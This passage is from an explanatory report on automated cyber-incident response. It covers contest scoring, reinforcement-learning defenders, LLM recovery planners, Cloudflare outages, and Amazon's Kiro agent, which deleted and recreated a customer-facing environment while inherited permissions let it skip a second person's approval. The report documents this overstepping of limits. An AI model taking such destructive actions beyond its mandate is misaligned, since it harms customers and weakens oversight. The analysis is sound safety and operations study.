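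Team Shellphish supposed that Xandra patched only when somebody was exploiting a program. Figures from one of Xandra's makers suggest otherwise. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, lists what each system's defence lost on programs that nobody ever exploited and gained on those that somebody did:

| System | Final score | Lost on programs never exploited | Gained on exploited programs | Net effect of defence |
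|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 477 | 8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 13,441 | 15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 25,308 | 13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 10,901 | 473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 25,385 | 8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 10,903 | 244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 27,971 | 3,280 | −24,690 |

Xandra must have patched many programs that didn't need it, but its patches were good enough to make up for this. Davidson counts only one case in which a rival got past them. His slides don't explain how he calculated the figures, but his result for Mechanical Phish is within 500 points of the team's own figure. Five of the seven systems would have done better if they had not defended themselves.

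### How much depends on the rules

The ranking depends heavily on the penalty the organisers chose for a successful attack. A program lost half its points for that round and none afterwards, whereas the theft of a company's customer database can do lasting harm. The ranking therefore doesn't show that automatic patching does more harm than good.

If an exploited program had instead scored nothing, the inactive system would have fallen to 232,600 points. Mechanical Phish, which lost 68 program-rounds to attackers according to Team Shellphish, would have kept at least 240,000, so patching almost everything would have beaten doing nothing. Xandra lost 61 program-rounds and Mayhem 160, so Xandra would probably have won. These estimates assume that the teams would have played the same way, which they wouldn't have, since they chose their strategies to suit the scoring.

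The downtime for installing a patch was equally artificial. Every patch took a program offline for exactly one round, whatever it changed. Outside the contest, some patches need no downtime, while technicians had to repair thousands of hospital machines one by one after McAfee's faulty update.

The contest also made disruption much easier to detect than it usually is. A payroll system, for example, has no complete test of everything its users need, but each contest program's author supplied software that could produce thousands of test interactions and the right answers. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, the programs also ran on a simplified platform with only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to its operating system.

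Speed and memory were harder to measure, even here. Before anyone could have patched a program, all seven copies were identical, yet average availability ranged from 0.982 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for the highest-scoring system. Price and colleagues note that some programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce their availability to zero. The organisers had padded the programs with unnecessary data and calculations to soften this effect, but teams could remove the padding to make room for their defences. Some patched programs therefore used fewer resources than the originals, so the results are a poor guide to how much time and memory the same defences would use in ordinary software.

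Mechanical Phish's makers were capable and had a great deal of test data, but their forecasts were far off. They expected rivals to exploit 70% of the programs, but the true figure was 24%. They expected to withdraw fewer than 2% of their patches, but withdrew 22%. Of the contest's results, this one applies best to companies, because a company's response system has to rely on estimates of the same two quantities.

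### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

DARPA held the final of a successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. Seven systems that used language models spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in real open-source software, again without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a patch earned 6 points if submitted immediately and 3 if submitted at the last minute, while proof of a flaw earned 1 or 2. The patch had to remove the flaw and preserve the program's functions, and the organisers tested it against the attacks that all the teams had found.

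Inaccurate submissions lowered a system's score for the piece of software involved. The penalty was almost zero at 90% accuracy, 6% of the points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Without these penalties, one system, RoboDuck, would have scored 16.3 more points and finished second.

The 2025 scoring that Zhang and colleagues describe has no penalty for downtime or for slowing a program. The systems submitted their patches instead of installing them on a running service, so there were no users to disrupt. In 2016 holding a patch back was often the better strategy, whereas the 2025 rules rewarded submitting a good one as soon as possible. The 2025 contest measured the ability to write patches but did not address when to install them.

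Tests can miss a bad patch. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws planted for the final to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running a model from early 2025. It patched 33 correctly, but human reviewers rejected other patches that had passed all the automatic checks. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, repeated the test with newer agents in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The best agent patched about 45 correctly, but roughly one in five of the patches that passed the checks was still wrong. An agent allowed to install any patch that passes its tests would have installed those too.

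## Response policies trained in simulation, and language models that plan recovery

The systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge followed strategies that their makers had chosen, such as patching everything. A defender can also learn a strategy by trial and error. Errors would be harmful on a working network, so researchers train the defender in a simulator. The simulator's designer decides how many points the defender loses for an intrusion and how many for disrupting its own users. If it loses no points for disruption, it has no incentive to avoid it.

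### How a defender learns

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning. The simulator tracks the state of the network, such as which machines the attacker controls. The defender sees only part of this, mostly through alerts. At each step, the defender chooses an action, the simulated attacker makes a move, and the simulator returns a reward, a number that is higher when the defender is doing better. An episode is a fixed number of steps. The defender's policy, usually a neural network, uses what the defender has seen to choose its next action. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely.

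The best-known simulator is CybORG, which TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, uses for a series of contests called the CAGE challenges. The second contest took entries from April to July 2022, according to Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* (2022). Its setting is a small factory network. The attacker starts with control of one user's computer and tries to reach the server that runs the factory. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, list the defender's actions:

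- *Monitor* scans the whole network for signs of attack, and *Analyse* examines one machine closely.
- *Decoy* sets up a fake service that wastes the attacker's time.
- *Remove* expels an attacker who has not yet gained root access.
- *Restore* returns a machine to a clean state, even if the attacker has root access.
- *Sleep* does nothing.

Counting each target separately, there are 145 actions. The reward at each step is

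reward = −0.1 × (user machines under attacker control) − (servers under attacker control) − 1 if the defender used Restore − 10 if the attacker disrupted the factory's server

The first term leaves out the computer where the attacker started, because the defender can't clean it. The short invented episode below is scored with this formula, assuming that a Restore works within the step.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward |
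|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | examines a user's computer | Monitor | 0 |
| 2 | breaks into it | Monitor | 0 |
| 3 | gains root access there | Analyse the computer | −0.1 |
| 4 | examines a server | Remove on the computer, which fails | −0.1 |
| 5 | breaks into the server | Monitor | −0.1 |
| 6 | gains root access there | Analyse the server | −1.1 |
| 7 | looks for the factory's server | Restore the server | −1.1 |
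| 8 | examines the first server again | Restore the computer | −1.0 |

The total is −3.5. If the defender had used Remove in step 3, before the attacker gained root access, it would have lost nothing up to that point. The penalty for a Restore is the same as for letting the attacker keep a server for one step or a user's computer for ten. Late in an episode, a policy could therefore score better by leaving the attacker on a user's computer, if the attacker did not use it to go further.

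The formula's only penalty for disruption is a fixed one for each Restore, which is the same for a spare laptop and a busy server. Remove has no penalty, even on a healthy machine. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a simulated user whose activity causes false positives, but the formula does not include that user's lost work.

Almost all entries scored a perfect 0 against an attacker that did nothing, so they had learned not to restore machines on a quiet network. Against active attackers, Kiely and colleagues found that three of the most successful entries reached similar scores in different ways. One examined machines and removed the attacker before it could gain root access, while the other two relied heavily on decoys.

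### Charging for lost work

In the fourth contest, held in 2024, every machine had a simulated user. TTCP's official documentation, *CAGE Challenge 4*, sets penalties for each time a user can't work, whether the attacker or the defender is responsible. The penalties also depend on the military mission under way. The table shows some of them.

| Part of the network | A user can't work | A user can't reach a service | The attacker disrupts operations, or a user reaches a compromised service |
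|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Operational Zone A, during its mission | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Operational Zone A, at other times | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A Restore now takes five steps, and the user can't work while it runs. If the user tries to work in every step, the defender loses 5 points for restoring a machine in Operational Zone A at a quiet time and 50 during the mission. A mistaken Restore could then lose the defender as many points as five successful acts of disruption by the attacker. This scoring is much closer to the idea behind the Toth–Kruegel model, that the harm of a response depends on who needs the machine.

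The simulator also subtracts a point for every Restore, which the documentation's penalty tables don't mention. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that this penalty accounts for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two learned defenders researchers commonly use for comparison. KEEP loses about 190 points per 500-step episode, which implies nearly 80 Restores. By its own criterion, only 45.6% of those Restores are correct.

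Small differences in these scores mean little. Rice and colleagues ran identical copies of KEEP on the same 100 episodes, and their averages differed by up to 14.9 points because the policy chooses partly at random. First and second place in the contest were less than five points apart.

Rice and colleagues also tested what happens when a supervisor overrides a learned defender. Their supervisor was a simple program that knew which machines the attacker held and ordered Restores. If the defender was still busy with an earlier action, the simulator silently dropped the order but still applied its penalty to the score. Against a more destructive attacker, about 40% of the orders to KEEP and 64% of those to H-MARL, the other common learned defender, never ran. Waiting until the defender was free improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL's by 316. A human supervisor who saw no error message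 would probably assume the order had worked.

### Waiting for enough evidence

The CAGE defenders have to learn both what to do and when. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) fix the order of the defender's actions in advance, so the defender only has to learn when to take each one. An early action might revoke users' certificates, which locks an attacker out of stolen accounts. The last action blocks all outside access, which stops the intrusion but also shuts down the service.

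At each step, the defender either continues as before or "stops", which means taking the next action on its list. It can't see whether an intrusion has begun, so it estimates the probability, called its belief, and updates it with Bayes' theorem as alerts arrive. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that when the defender can stop only once, at least one optimal policy is to stop as soon as the belief exceeds a threshold. With several stops, there are several thresholds.

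Suppose the defender believes there is a 2% chance that an intrusion is under way, and a burst of alerts is ten times as likely during an intrusion as at other times (these figures are invented). One burst raises the belief to about 17%, a second to 67% and a third to 95%. With a threshold of 60%, the defender acts after the second. Axelsson's arithmetic on false alarms applies here too, but the defender can let evidence build up before it acts. A stopping policy compares acting now with waiting for another observation, rather than with never acting, as the expected-cost rule does. Waiting gives a real attacker time to do more damage.

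Hammar and Stadler reward the defender for keeping the service running and penalise it for losses from an intrusion, so cutting off clients too early lowers the score. To get realistic numbers, they built a working copy of an organisation's network, ran attacks and responses on it, and recorded statistics on the alerts. They used these statistics in a faster simulator, where an algorithm called T-SPSA adjusted the thresholds over many episodes, and then tested the adjusted thresholds on the copy. T-SPSA outperformed the leading general-purpose algorithms they compared it with. However, their attacker starts at a random time and then follows a fixed sequence of steps, which makes the alerts easier to learn from than those of an attacker who adapts.

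### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

In September 2026, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues published a more demanding test, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained policies in a simulator and ran them on 37 virtual machines belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated users sent email and opened files while an automated attacker worked for two hours. The defender could only shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

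Each machine has ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender loses points equal to the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings for each machine the attacker controls. It also loses the availability rating for each machine it has shut down, and half that rating for each machine whose traffic it blocks. For the payroll server, the penalty per step is 7 for attacker control, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for a block. If the attacker would not spread further, shutting down the server is therefore worthwhile only if the defender is more than 71% sure that the attacker controls it.

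Nyberg and colleagues compared two learned policies with a simple rule that responds to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading logs. They trained one policy on perfect alerts and the other with 1% false and 1% missing alerts. The "direct" attacker headed for the payroll server, while the "exploring" one chose its targets more freely. The table gives average costs with simulated users present.

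| Defender | Direct: attack damage | Direct: disruption | Direct: total | Exploring: attack damage | Exploring: disruption | Exploring: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, faulty alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
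| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The policy trained on perfect alerts is the worst defender in the table when disruption is counted along with attack damage, although it does very well on attack damage alone. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and did about as well as the three people who faced the same attack. Against the exploring attacker, the policy trained on faulty alerts did better than doing nothing, but the two people who faced that attacker had only a third as much combined damage and disruption as the policy did. Five people are a small sample, but the difference is large.

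Every automated defender that took actions did worse with simulated users present, mainly because the users' activity set off false alerts. Against the direct attacker, adding users raised the better policy's penalty from 3,214 to 5,812. Against the exploring attacker, the penalty rose only from 7,779 to 8,597, possibly because that attacker set off similar alerts anyway. Each kind of alert was false about 3.3% of the time when users were active, more than three times the rate in the better policy's training. A policy trained with a more realistic rate might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

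The ranking also depends on the ratings. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that if damage from the direct attacker counted for roughly 30% more, some of the automated defenders would be worth using. They conclude that the approach is still far from practical, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

The researchers also reported several mishaps. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also cut it off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. The simulated users could at first turn machines on, so they kept undoing the defender's shutdowns. For several rounds, a fault had disabled the attacker, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the results with those from doing nothing.

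### When the attacker or the network changes

A policy learns to beat the attackers in its simulator. Kiely and colleagues write that a policy trained against a single attacker does poorly against others, while one trained against several does less well against each than a specialist trained only against that attacker. The most successful entries in the second CAGE contest trained a specialist for each known attacker and a selector to identify which attacker was present. This helps only if the attacker resembles one that a specialist was trained against.

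Rice and colleagues changed the attacker in the fourth contest so that it concentrated on disruption and returned to machines it already controlled. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. The new attacker would have done more damage to any defender, so these figures overstate the effect of facing an unfamiliar attacker. But when the supervisor described earlier gave its orders at the right moments, it recovered 67% of KEEP's added loss and 59% of H-MARL's. Much of the added loss was avoidable, at least for a defender that knew exactly where the attacker was.

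Changes to the network can be just as hard to handle. The fourth CAGE contest generated a new network for every episode, with varying numbers of machines. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that its entry finished fifth, the highest of any without hand-written rules. The organisers blamed the weaker results of the other learned entries mainly on their inability to adapt to the changing networks. The fifth-placed entry represented the network as a graph, so its policy could process any number of machines in the same way. Nyberg and colleagues used a similar design, and removing up to three minor machines made no significant difference to their results.

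Moving a policy from a simulator to real software is harder. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. If the simulator has no ordinary users, the policy may learn to defend the network in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% after policies moved from simulation to emulation, which runs real programs on virtual machines but still has no real users or attackers. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation using a response policy learned this way on a production network.

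### Language models that plan a recovery

A language model can read alerts and log entries as text and has some knowledge of security before any special training, so it can plan a response without a hand-built simulator. However, it can also hallucinate, proposing an action that sounds plausible but is wrong or unrelated to the incident.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a fairly small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 68,000 examples of incidents and correct answers. Before planning, their software looks up current information about any known flaws named in the logs. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, extended the method with a model of the same size and 50,000 of the examples. Their version works as follows:

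1. The model reads the logs and estimates the recovery state, which consists of six yes-or-no answers. Has the defender contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, protected the system against a repeat, and restored service?
2. It proposes three possible next actions.
3. For each action, it imagines three complete recoveries, predicting the state after every step until all six answers are yes.
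4. The software picks the action with the shortest average recovery.
5. After the action, the software compares the alerts that arrive with those the model predicted. If they differ too much, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests another explanation of what the attacker is doing, and planning starts again.

The third and fourth steps are meant to filter out hallucinated actions. If the attack comes from an infected server, updating an unrelated mail program should leave all six answers unchanged, so every imagined recovery that starts with that update takes longer. Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more planning time can make the probability of choosing a hallucinated action as small as desired. But the same model proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so if it wrongly predicts that the update will contain the attack, the comparison may favour the update.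 The fifth step provides an outside check, but only after the action is taken.

On logs from recorded incidents, the 2025 method recovered up to 22% faster than much larger general-purpose models and performed about as well as a reinforcement learning method trained separately for each incident. Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with similar failure rates. Those three models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Gao and colleagues' model estimated all six parts of the state correctly in 98% of 17,600 test examples.

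These percentages measure only time to recovery, which the 2026 paper counts in artificial units. Each action takes one unit, plus another if GPT-5.2 rates it superfluous or not very effective, and a plan that never reaches full recovery takes 20. In one of the paper's examples, the plan for a server infected with ransomware is to disconnect the server, check the network for other victims, copy the disk as evidence, wipe the machine, upgrade all the servers and restore the data from a backup. This takes six units if every action is useful. A plan that disconnected the whole network in the first step could also take six, even though many more people would lose service. The model is instructed to minimise unnecessary disruption, but the score has no separate penalty for it.

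The recovery state can't represent self-inflicted damage either. The instructions allow an answer to change from no to yes but never back. If an action breaks a restored service, the model can't record this, so its simulated recoveries will never include such a setback. Planning also starts with all six answers at no, which assumes a real attack. The model was weakest at predicting alerts during normal activity, which are false alarms by definition. It scored 0.57 out of 1 on these, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics.

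The method is also slow. Gao and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce a five-action plan. Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can encrypt systems or spread within a few minutes.

They intend their 2025 system to advise human operators, which matters because they place no limits on what an action may be. It can be a single command or a long procedure in plain English. Unlike a Restore in the CAGE contests, an action has no preset penalty, so the operator has to judge the likely disruption when the system proposes it.

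## Cloudflare, February 2025: one takedown that stopped a storage service

People can badly misjudge how much disruption an action will cause. On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a complaint about a phishing page, a web page that imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. The page was on R2, Cloudflare's storage service, where customers keep files for their websites and programs. The employee disabled the R2 Gateway, which every request to R2 passes through, instead of blocking the part of R2 that held the page. For 59 minutes, every customer's uploads, downloads and other operations on R2 failed.

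*Cloudflare incident on February 6, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) attributes the incident to human error and insufficient checks in the company's tools. A person, not software, chose the action, but the tool let that person switch off one of Cloudflare's main services while handling a routine complaint. Cloudflare considers this a failure of its controls first and of operator training second.

### From the takedown to the recovery

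| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The operator disables the R2 Gateway |
| 08:14 | Requests to R2 begin to fail |
| 08:17 | Critical alerts go off, and an engineer on call starts investigating a minute later |
| 08:33 | The engineer has not found the cause and calls in a senior colleague |
| 08:42 | The R2 team finds the disablement in the service's deployment history and configuration |
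| 08:46 | The engineer tries to re-enable the gateway, but the internal admin tool is down because it relies on R2 |
| 08:49 | The engineer asks an operations team with lower-level access for help |
| 08:57 | The operations team starts to re-enable the gateway |
| 09:09 | The R2 team redeploys the gateway |
| 09:13 | R2 is working normally again |

Alerts came within five minutes of the takedown, but finding the cause took another 25. R2's engineers were presumably looking for a technical fault and didn't know that a colleague handling abuse complaints had switched their service off.

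More than half of the outage, 31 minutes, came after Cloudflare had found the cause. The admin tool relied on R2, so Cloudflare could not start re-enabling the gateway until 08:57 instead of 08:46, which probably added about 11 minutes. After re-enabling the gateway, Cloudflare also had to redeploy it to rebuild its routing across the network, because disabling it had stopped all its running processes. The stored files were safe because they sit in a separate system behind the gateway.

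### What failed along with R2

Several other Cloudflare services keep their data in R2. Stream, which hosts videos, could not accept or deliver them. Vectorize, a database used in AI applications, failed on 75% of queries and on every attempt to change data. Cache Reserve, which stores copies of customers' web content, failed completely, but visitors to customers' sites saw no errors because Cloudflare fetched the content from the customers' own servers instead.

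The log delivery service, which sends customers records of their traffic, lost data permanently. Jobs delivering logs to R2 lost up to 13.6% of them, and jobs delivering logs elsewhere lost up to 4.5%. The other jobs shared computing resources with the R2 jobs, which used everything available while trying to hold and deliver data that R2 couldn't accept. The other jobs' queues then filled up and dropped their oldest entries. Engineers stopped this by switching off log delivery to R2. A dependency model like Toth's would have missed the losses in the other jobs unless someone had included the shared resources in it.

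### Four gaps and Cloudflare's fixes

The action was far broader than the threat, because the operator handling one harmful page had a tool that could disable a product used by all R2 customers. Cloudflare's fixes restrict actions beyond those its abuse system recommends, which suggests that the operator had taken such an action. Cloudflare removed the option to disable products from the abuse-review screen while it worked on better safeguards. It also planned to reserve these additional actions for a smaller group of senior operators and to require a second person's approval. That approval will help only if the request makes clear what is about to stop working.

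The tool also failed to recognise the R2 account as one of Cloudflare's own. Cloudflare's teams run their services from internal accounts, and its abuse system had no rule against disabling products in them. An existing check prevented operators from blocking internal hostnames, but nobody had extended it to products. SnortSam's list of addresses never to block has the same weakness, because it protects only the addresses someone has added. Cloudflare has since blocked product disablement in internal accounts, and it began changing how it creates these accounts so that protection no longer depends on staff labelling them correctly. These changes protect Cloudflare's own services, but a customer whom an operator picks by mistake still depends on the second person to notice.

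Nobody had a direct way to turn the service back on, which Cloudflare gives as one reason the recovery was slow. None of the seven fixes in its report adds such a way. Cloudflare says the list is incomplete, though, so it may have worked on the problem without mentioning it.

The list also has no fix for the admin tool's reliance on R2, and similar problems arose when faulty configuration changes disrupted much of Cloudflare's network on 18 November and 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both outages, and circular dependencies slowed some of the work. Customers had a similar problem in November. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings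 to get around the outage.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways for staff to access 18 key services, and on 7 April more than 200 employees practised using them. The drill matters because an emergency route that nobody uses can stop working unnoticed. The backup routes are also a security risk, since attackers would want to use them.

### Which responses can be undone, and when

Researchers were working on rollback two decades before the R2 outage. Zhang and Gong (2004), in *Rollbackable Automated Intrusion Response System*, objected that response systems reacted when an attack appeared but not when it turned out to be over, or never to have existed. A block would then stay in place until somebody removed it. Their system breaks each response into elementary operations and records them. Some of these have an inverse:

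| Operation | Example | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Add | add a rule that blocks an address | remove |
| Enable | switch on extra logging | disable |
| Lock | lock a user account | unlock |
| Shut down | shut down a machine | start up |
| Send | send the administrator an alarm | none |
| Kill | end a user's session | none |

To undo a response, the software works backwards from the last operation, reversing each one that can be reversed and skipping the rest. If it had sent the administrator an alarm, then blocked an address and then locked an account, it would unlock the account, unblock the address and skip the alarm, since the administrator would already have received it.

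Disabling the R2 Gateway would count as reversible in this scheme, because somebody can enable it again. But the scheme assumes the software can still reach the device it has to change, and Cloudflare's engineers couldn't reach the gateway with their usual tool.

Zhang and Gong's system undoes a response in four situations:

1. The detector gets new evidence and withdraws its alert.
2. The system had predicted the attacker's next step and acted early, and the prediction proves wrong.
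3. No related alert arrives for a set time. The system treats alerts as related if they share certain features, usually the source and target addresses.
4. An administrator orders it.

As with SnortSam's expiring blocks, an attacker can outwait the set time in the third case.

Zhang and Gong used attack data from CERNET, China's education and research network, to estimate the average cost per attack at about 50,217 without rollback and 392 with it. The difference follows almost entirely from their assumptions. They assumed that disruption grows in proportion to time, that a person takes a day to lift a response, and that the software takes ten minutes. A day is 144 times as long as ten minutes, which is close to the 128-fold difference in cost. They also left out the damage an attacker could do if the software lifted a response too early. Still, the calculation illustrates that even a mildly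 disruptive response can do a lot of harm if everyone forgets about it.

In practice, people could easily forget to turn off a countermeasure. *ADEPTS* gave its responses expiry times, but *Towards a Temporal Response Taxonomy* (2013) observed that response systems of its day only selected a countermeasure, and people still had to follow up on it and deactivate it by hand.

### What rollback cannot restore

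An inverse operation may not restore everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever took the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

The R2 takedown met at most one of these. Cloudflare could rebuild the gateway, but the engineer on call needed another team to do it, and customers' programs had been receiving errors for an hour. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They put actions that affect availability in the second most serious class, where an AI agent should ask a person every time. That rule alone wouldn't have prevented the R2 outage, because a person was already making the decision.

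Rollback can also destroy work done since the action. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits, while merging the versions removed only the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. A check that only compared the database before and after would have passed, even though the new row was lost. These were small tests on invented data, but the problem is familiar from intrusion response. Restoring a server from last night's backup removes the attacker's changes along with everything users did today.

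Designers of AI agents have begun to build in rollback. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system whose "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if a repair makes things worse, much as Zhang and Gong proposed. But such designs are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still.

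### Takedowns without a person

Software was handling most of Cloudflare's phishing reports before the R2 outage. In *How Cloudflare is using automation to tackle phishing head on*, Cloudflare (2025) says it resolved 37% of these reports automatically in the first half of 2024 and 78% in the second half. The median time to act on reports about phishing pages it hosted fell from 3.4 days to under an hour, giving those pages far less time to collect passwords.

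The software scans the reported page, compares it with lists of known threats and runs machine-learning classifiers on it. It then suggests a verdict and a remedy, using rules based on how Cloudflare's investigators used to decide such cases. Inconclusive cases go to a person. Cloudflare acknowledges that some reports are mistaken and that others are deliberate attempts to get a legitimate site taken down. Deliberate false reports are forged alerts, and anyone can submit one through a web form.

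The 78% probably includes reports that the software dismissed, so it isn't the share that ended in a takedown. Cloudflare also doesn't suggest that the software could disable an entire product, as the operator did. But taking content down in response to a complaint was already largely automated.

A year later, an automated task at Cloudflare did make a similarly broad error. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces these to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff used to remove address ranges by hand when customers asked, and Cloudflare wrote the task to automate this as part of its work to prevent outages. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to request only the ranges awaiting deletion. It left one value in the request blank, so the server returned every range, and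 the task began deleting them all.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges, so the customers' services on them were unreachable. The difficulty of the repair depended on how far the deletion had gone. Many customers could switch their ranges back on in the control panel. For about 300 ranges, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to restore those settings on machines across the network. According to the timeline, the last ranges came back just over five hours after the first had disappeared, but Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service lost its connection, tried the control panel but found its ranges locked as "Withdrawn", so it had to wait for Cloudflare.

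Cloudflare plans to keep snapshots of working settings so that it can quickly restore them. It also plans a circuit breaker, which halts changes that happen too fast or affect too much. The circuit breaker could halt the deletion of a quarter of all ranges within an hour because deletions on that scale are abnormal, without checking whether they are correct. A similar limit on how many customers one action may affect could have stopped the R2 takedown, if the tool had been able to count the customers behind the gateway.

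## AI agents with live permissions: the AWS and PocketOS outages

Cloudflare's task deleted customers' address ranges because of a mistake in its code. An AI agent can also choose a deletion that nobody programmed or asked for. Two such deletions became public in 2026. One interrupted a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the other removed the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Both agents were doing repair or maintenance work, not responding to an attack.

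### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system for AWS customers had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which the system ran. Several employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

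In a public rebuttal, Amazon confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters report that this was one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could happen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

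The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration in its rebuttal, and it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So there may well have been two incidents, only one of them in AWS.

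Neither account describes the fault Kiro was trying to fix, so it's hard to judge how bad its choice was. Deleting and recreating an environment is a common repair in cloud computing, because software can often rebuild the environment from a written description. It resembles the Restore action in the CAGE contests, which also makes a machine unavailable to its users while the action runs. Kiro may have correctly predicted that rebuilding would clear the fault but underestimated how long customers would have to wait.

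### How the second approval dropped out

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve changes like these, but the engineers in both incidents didn't need that approval. Gizmodo similarly reported that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

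Amazon has not published the details, but inherited permissions can defeat a two-person rule in a simple way:

1. An engineer signs in under a role and starts the agent.
2. The agent sends its commands under the same role.
3. The live system checks what the role may do. It can't tell whether the engineer or the agent chose the command.
4. If the role requires a second approval, the command waits for one. If the role is exempt, the command runs at once.

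The agent doesn't have to break in or bypass a check. The exemption may have been harmless for years because the engineer who held it knew when to ask a colleague anyway.

Amazon says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, and that users can configure which actions it may take. But that authorisation comes from the person already using Kiro. It is unclear from Amazon's statements whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking.

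After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. If an engineer counts as the reviewer of a change written by an agent, only one person has thought about the change, instead of the two who do when a colleague approves an engineer's work. The Kiro team later wrote rules for its own triage agent.

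### PocketOS, April 2026

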